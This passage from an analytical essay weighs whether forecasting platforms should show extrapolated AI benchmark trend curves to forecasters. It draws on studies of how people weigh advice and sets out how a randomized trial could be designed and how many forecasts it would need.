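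An AI benchmark rarely has eight independent forecasts, so a platform would more likely draw three or four curves itself from the same scores. It would use different fitting windows and include at least one curve that levels off at an estimated ceiling. The curves would show forecasters how much the extrapolation depends on choices that the data can't settle. But agreement between curves fitted to the same scores is much weaker evidence than agreement between research groups, and some forecasters might not notice the difference.

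People also read charts with several curves in different ways. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants averaged the forecasts by eye, while others picked one and ignored the rest. Some relied on accidental features, such as the point where two lines crossed. When readers average by eye, the platform's choice of curves can greatly affect their estimates. For example, trends fitted over METR's three windows would take a five-hour time horizon to 18, 34 or 86 hours after a year, an average of 46. If the platform left out the slowest curve, the average would be 60.

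Showing several trend curves may move forecasters further from their own forecasts than showing one. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw advice and then revised. When the advice came from one personal AI assistant, they moved 41% of the way towards it on average. When a company's AI also gave a recommendation, they put 35% of the weight on their own forecast. The researchers calculated these two figures differently, so the size of the change is uncertain.

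### A forecast first, the trend second

Metaculus already hides the crowd's forecast on new questions for a time, which is a precedent for showing a trend only after a delay. Metaculus' *FAQ* doesn't say how long the forecast stays hidden, but under an older rule Metaculus waited until ten people had answered. The site has also used longer hidden periods in a competition, which *Metaculus launches quarterly cup tournament* describes as a way to identify and reward exceptional forecasters.

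These rules show that a platform can delay a display without driving forecasters away, but they don't guarantee that everyone's first forecast is independent. Someone who arrives a month after the question opens sees the crowd's forecast before answering. To get independent first forecasts, the platform would have to hide the trend from each person until they had entered one.

One risk is that people who have just committed to a number will defend it. One explanation in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* for why people underuse advice is that they stay too close to their own first estimate and think less about the alternative.

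Experiments in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2011) suggest that asking for a first estimate isn't the main problem. Students estimated the calories in a food, saw five other people's estimates, and gave a final answer. They kept their own number 52.5% of the time, and their average error was 76.2 calories. Other students saw six people's estimates without knowing what the food was, and their average error was 66.0. In a separate study, students who knew the food but gave no first estimate had an average error of 76.0. Knowing the food seems to have been enough to make them favour some estimates over others. Forecasters on AI questions will also have opinions, whether or not the platform asks for them first.

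People usually respond to advice they see after answering. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 data sets and found that people moved 39% of the way towards advice on average. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested pathologists, an AI's estimate had a weight of about 44% in the final answer. Both figures are far above the 14% from the 2018 HFC trial, where people could see the model forecast before answering. The tasks differ too much to credit the delay for this, but showing a trend after people answer clearly doesn't mean they will ignore it.

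A trend display would change forecasts much more at a 39% weight than at a 14% weight. If forecasters are 20 points too low and the trend line is 5 points too high, a 39% weight cuts their error to about 10 points, while a 14% weight cuts it to 16.5. But the pathologists moved towards the AI's estimate whether it would improve or worsen their own, so a bad trend line might also do more harm at the higher weight.

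Delaying the trend line could also make forecasters more selective about using it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of slowing people down: making them click a button to see an AI's suggestion, having them decide first without the AI, and making them wait 30 seconds. It found that these can reduce overreliance on AI. In a tournament, a delay would help most when the trend line is poor.

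The clearest advantage of asking for a forecast before showing the trend is that the platform gets two sets of forecasts, one from before people saw the trend and one from after. The platform can publish either set, measure how much the trend changed people's forecasts, and make its own combination of the trend and the independent forecasts. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy.

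Entering a second forecast takes time. If revising takes a minute per question, a six-question LEAP survey would grow from 44 minutes to 50 for the median expert. The platform would also have to score the first forecast, because otherwise people could type any number to reveal the trend. It could, for example, pick one of each person's two forecasts at random and score only that one.

Showing the trend only on request is hard to justify as the main design, because it takes as much upkeep as showing it by default and few people may look. It makes more sense as an extra for forecasters who want to see the data or try another fitting window.

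### Which questions suit a trend

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. No rule for choosing questions can remove that weakness, but a platform can avoid series that are too short, keep changing or have almost reached their limit.

How much history a series needs depends on how far ahead the question looks. Suppose a straight line is the right shape, at least on a logarithmic scale, and individual records typically miss it by an amount s. If there are n records over a period of length T, the typical error of a forecast h beyond the last record is

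s × √[1 + 1/n + (h + T/2)²/S],

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the records' dates and the middle of the period. For evenly spaced records, this gives the following errors, as multiples of s:

| How far ahead the question looks | 4 records | 10 records |
|---|---|---|
| Half the length of the data | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| The same length | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Twice the length | 3.5 | 2.7 |

These figures are the best case because they assume the trend continues. A reasonable starting rule would require at least six records and limit the forecast to half the time span of the data. METR's time horizons, with 11 records since 2019, easily meet this rule for a one-year question. A benchmark launched six months ago would support a forecast of three months at most.

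The scores also have to come from the same tasks, scored the same way. FrontierMath doesn't meet this condition for much of 2026 because Epoch AI corrected the test partway through the series. The platform could restart the trend line with scores from the corrected version, but it would have too few records for a while.

A curve adds little near a benchmark's ceiling, so a platform might show only the latest score and the estimated ceiling once the score passes four-fifths of that ceiling. METR found a related problem in a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. Both groups said that better-than-human scores on RE-Bench would hardly change their views about AI research, because many already expected such scores by 2027.

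These conditions exclude many AI questions, including those with only one past value and those about events that have never happened. For these questions, the platform could say that it has no suitable trend, so forecasters don't mistake a missing line for a forecast of no change.

### What the display should state

Forecasters can judge a trend only if they know how it was made. For a time-horizon question, the text beside the curves might read: "This chart shows METR's 50% time horizon, with data to 30 January. The main curve is an exponential fitted to records since 2023, with no ceiling. Our staff chose it before the question opened. Our last 12 curves of this kind were wrong by a factor of 1.8 on average, and nine were too low." The accuracy figures are invented.

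The text shown with a trend should give the date of the data. With that date, LEAP's panellists could have seen in May 2026 that their baseline was older than METR's latest result. For a benchmark, the text should also give the assumed ceiling on scores and the reason for it, such as the share of faulty problems.

Showing how accurate past extrapolations were may do the most to change how people use the trend. In the meta-analysis, information about an adviser's quality was the strongest predictor of how much people followed the advice. A new platform would have to say that it has no record yet. It could test its method on older data, but only if it includes series that later broke from their trends as well as the well-known ones that continued.

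Readers should also know who chose the curve and when. A benchmark's developer may want progress to look fast, and staff who have already seen the crowd's forecast may favour a curve that agrees with it. A written rule for choosing the data window and the curve's ceiling, fixed before the question opens, would limit both problems.

### Accuracy or a record of beliefs?

If a tournament's organizers want accurate forecasts, they have good reason to influence forecasters in ways that improve their answers. Showing a trend creates a problem for an expert panel such as LEAP, whose experts Murphy and colleagues chose because policymakers would be likely to consult them. If all the experts see the same trend, the panel's results will partly repeat it instead of showing what the experts think on their own.

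Showing experts a trend could make them appear to disagree less. Across LEAP's questions, differences between experts account for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. If every expert gave the displayed trend 14% of the weight and stayed as uncertain as before, the variance between experts would fall by 26%, because 0.86² is about 0.74. A report would then show more consensus only because the experts had seen the same chart.

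In a repeated survey, the effect of a new display can also be mistaken for a change of opinion. METR's trend since 2023 pointed to a time horizon of 5.8 hours. If LEAP had added that trend to its next survey on the question, and the experts had given it a 14% weight, their median forecast would have risen from 3.4 hours to about 3.7 without any news about AI.

A panel can't completely avoid influencing its members, because even a baseline figure influences them, and without one some answers would reflect confusion more than belief. A panel that wants both accuracy and a record of beliefs could ask for a forecast with only the baseline, then show the trend and ask again. The first answers would continue the existing series of forecasts, and the second would show how experts respond to the trend.

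Panels can also ask about a trend without presenting it as a forecast. METR's pilot used hypothetical results to find where its two groups disagreed about AI speeding up AI research. Experts gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects, experts gave 20.5% and superforecasters gave 18%. A panel could similarly ask what share of work AI would assist if time horizons stayed on their recent trend.

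### How to run a trial

A trial could compare three displays: a history chart, a history chart with several curves from the start, and a history chart that adds the same curves after the forecaster makes a first forecast. Testing all six designs would take about twice as many forecasters. The platform would assign people to questions rather than letting them choose, as the HFC's SAGE platform did, and pick a display at random for each person on each question. One forecaster might see only the history chart for Cybench but also see curves for time horizons. Because everyone would use all three displays, a few highly skilled people couldn't make one display look better than the others, as may have happened in the 2018 HFC trial.

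Seeing curves on some questions might prompt people to look for trends on the others. To detect this, the platform could show some forecasters only charts throughout. It should also hide the crowd's forecast and the comments until people have submitted their final answers, so that those who have seen the curves can't pass the information on to those meant to see only a chart.

Everyone should enter two forecasts, including those who never see a curve, because some people change their minds on a second look anyway. For people who see the trend after their first forecast, the platform can calculate the model weight directly:

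(final forecast − first forecast) / (trend − first forecast).

If the platform shows several curves, it has to decide in advance which one counts as the trend. It should also leave out people whose first forecast was already close to the trend, just as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* excluded gaps of less than five units from a similar measure.

For people who see curves from the start, the platform would have to use the chart-only group for comparison, as Abeliuk and colleagues did. *Beyond AI advice* used both approaches, measuring changes directly where it had people's initial decisions and using a control group where it didn't. It also calculated acceptance rates separately for right and wrong advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs, likewise scored the cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed. A tournament should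 do the same, because a display is of little use if people follow it only when they already agree with it.

The platform should mainly compare the accuracy of individual and aggregate forecasts under each display, using the same number of people in each aggregate. It should also check how often people's ranges contain the outcome. It should score forecasts on fixed dates. The HFC scored every day a question was open and gave people their group's median score for days before their first forecast, so individual scores depended partly on other people.

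Some questions should involve series likely to saturate during the trial, such as a benchmark already at 60% or 70% of its ceiling. A trial with only fast-growing series couldn't show how much a poor extrapolation harms forecasts.

### How many forecasts?

For a standard comparison of two groups, the number of independent observations needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

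| Difference (standard deviations) | Observations per group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.3 | 174 |

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average forecaster in the better group would beat 54% of the other group. But it may be unrealistic to expect a larger effect, since even the complete SAGE system beat the human-only crowd by 0.126 standard deviations. The 2019 HFC comparison of charts with and without model forecasts had groups of 190 and 158 people, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations or more in people's average scores. Its failure to find a clear benefit therefore doesn't rule out a useful one.

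A thousand people answering one question don't provide a thousand independent tests of a trend display. They all see the same curves, which are either good or bad for that question. Suppose the benefit of the display varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of the estimated average benefit is then

0.3²/Q + 2/N,

where Q is the number of questions and N is the number of forecasts per group. Even with unlimited forecasters, the trial would need 71 questions to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably. With 150 questions, it would need about 3,000 forecasts per group, or 20 people per group on each question.

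For three displays, that makes 9,000 first forecasts, which 300 people could provide by answering 30 questions each. AI Digest attracted 421 respondents in 2025, so recruiting 300 is realistic. Finding 150 AI questions with suitable data would be harder and probably take several years. Results for the crowd would be less precise than for individuals, because each question gives only one aggregate forecast per display.

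### Why one year isn't enough

Because AI benchmarks tend to move together, a year of fast progress would make almost any optimistic display look good. Suppose showing trend curves improves forecasts by 0.3 standard deviations in fast years and worsens them by 0.2 in slow ones. If the two kinds of year are equally common, the average benefit is only 0.05. But a trial in a fast year would show a benefit of about 0.3, and adding forecasters would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the average.

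Running the trial for several years reduces the standard error, but slowly. In this example, the standard error on the average benefit would still be 0.125 after four years, more than twice the benefit.

Mixing question types makes a test run within a single year more informative. The platform could include benchmarks close to their ceiling, where an optimistic curve can overshoot even when AI is advancing quickly. It could add questions about computing power and public concern, where past crowds have sometimes expected too much change, and economic or energy series that AI progress barely affects. If the curves helped only on AI benchmarks during a year of fast AI progress, they probably just happened to point in the right direction. Improvement across all these types would be better evidence that people forecast more accurately with curves.

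As another safeguard, the platform could randomise which curve each forecaster sees. From a time horizon of five hours, for example, some forecasters could see the slow extrapolation to 18 hours and others the fast one to 86, each labelled with its fitting window. If the first group's final forecasts averaged 23 hours and the second group's 32.5, the 9.5-hour difference would be 14% of the 68 hours between the curves. That 14% would be the model weight, and because the platform could calculate it before the outcome was known, a fast or slow year couldn't distort it. The platform would need to adjust prizes, because forecasters shown the worse curve would be at a disadvantage.

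The platform could then apply that weight to curves it had saved in earlier years and estimate how much each would have helped or harmed the crowd's forecasts. This assumes people would have treated the old curves as they treat the new ones, but the platform could use outcomes from years of both slow and fast AI progress without waiting for more questions to resolve.
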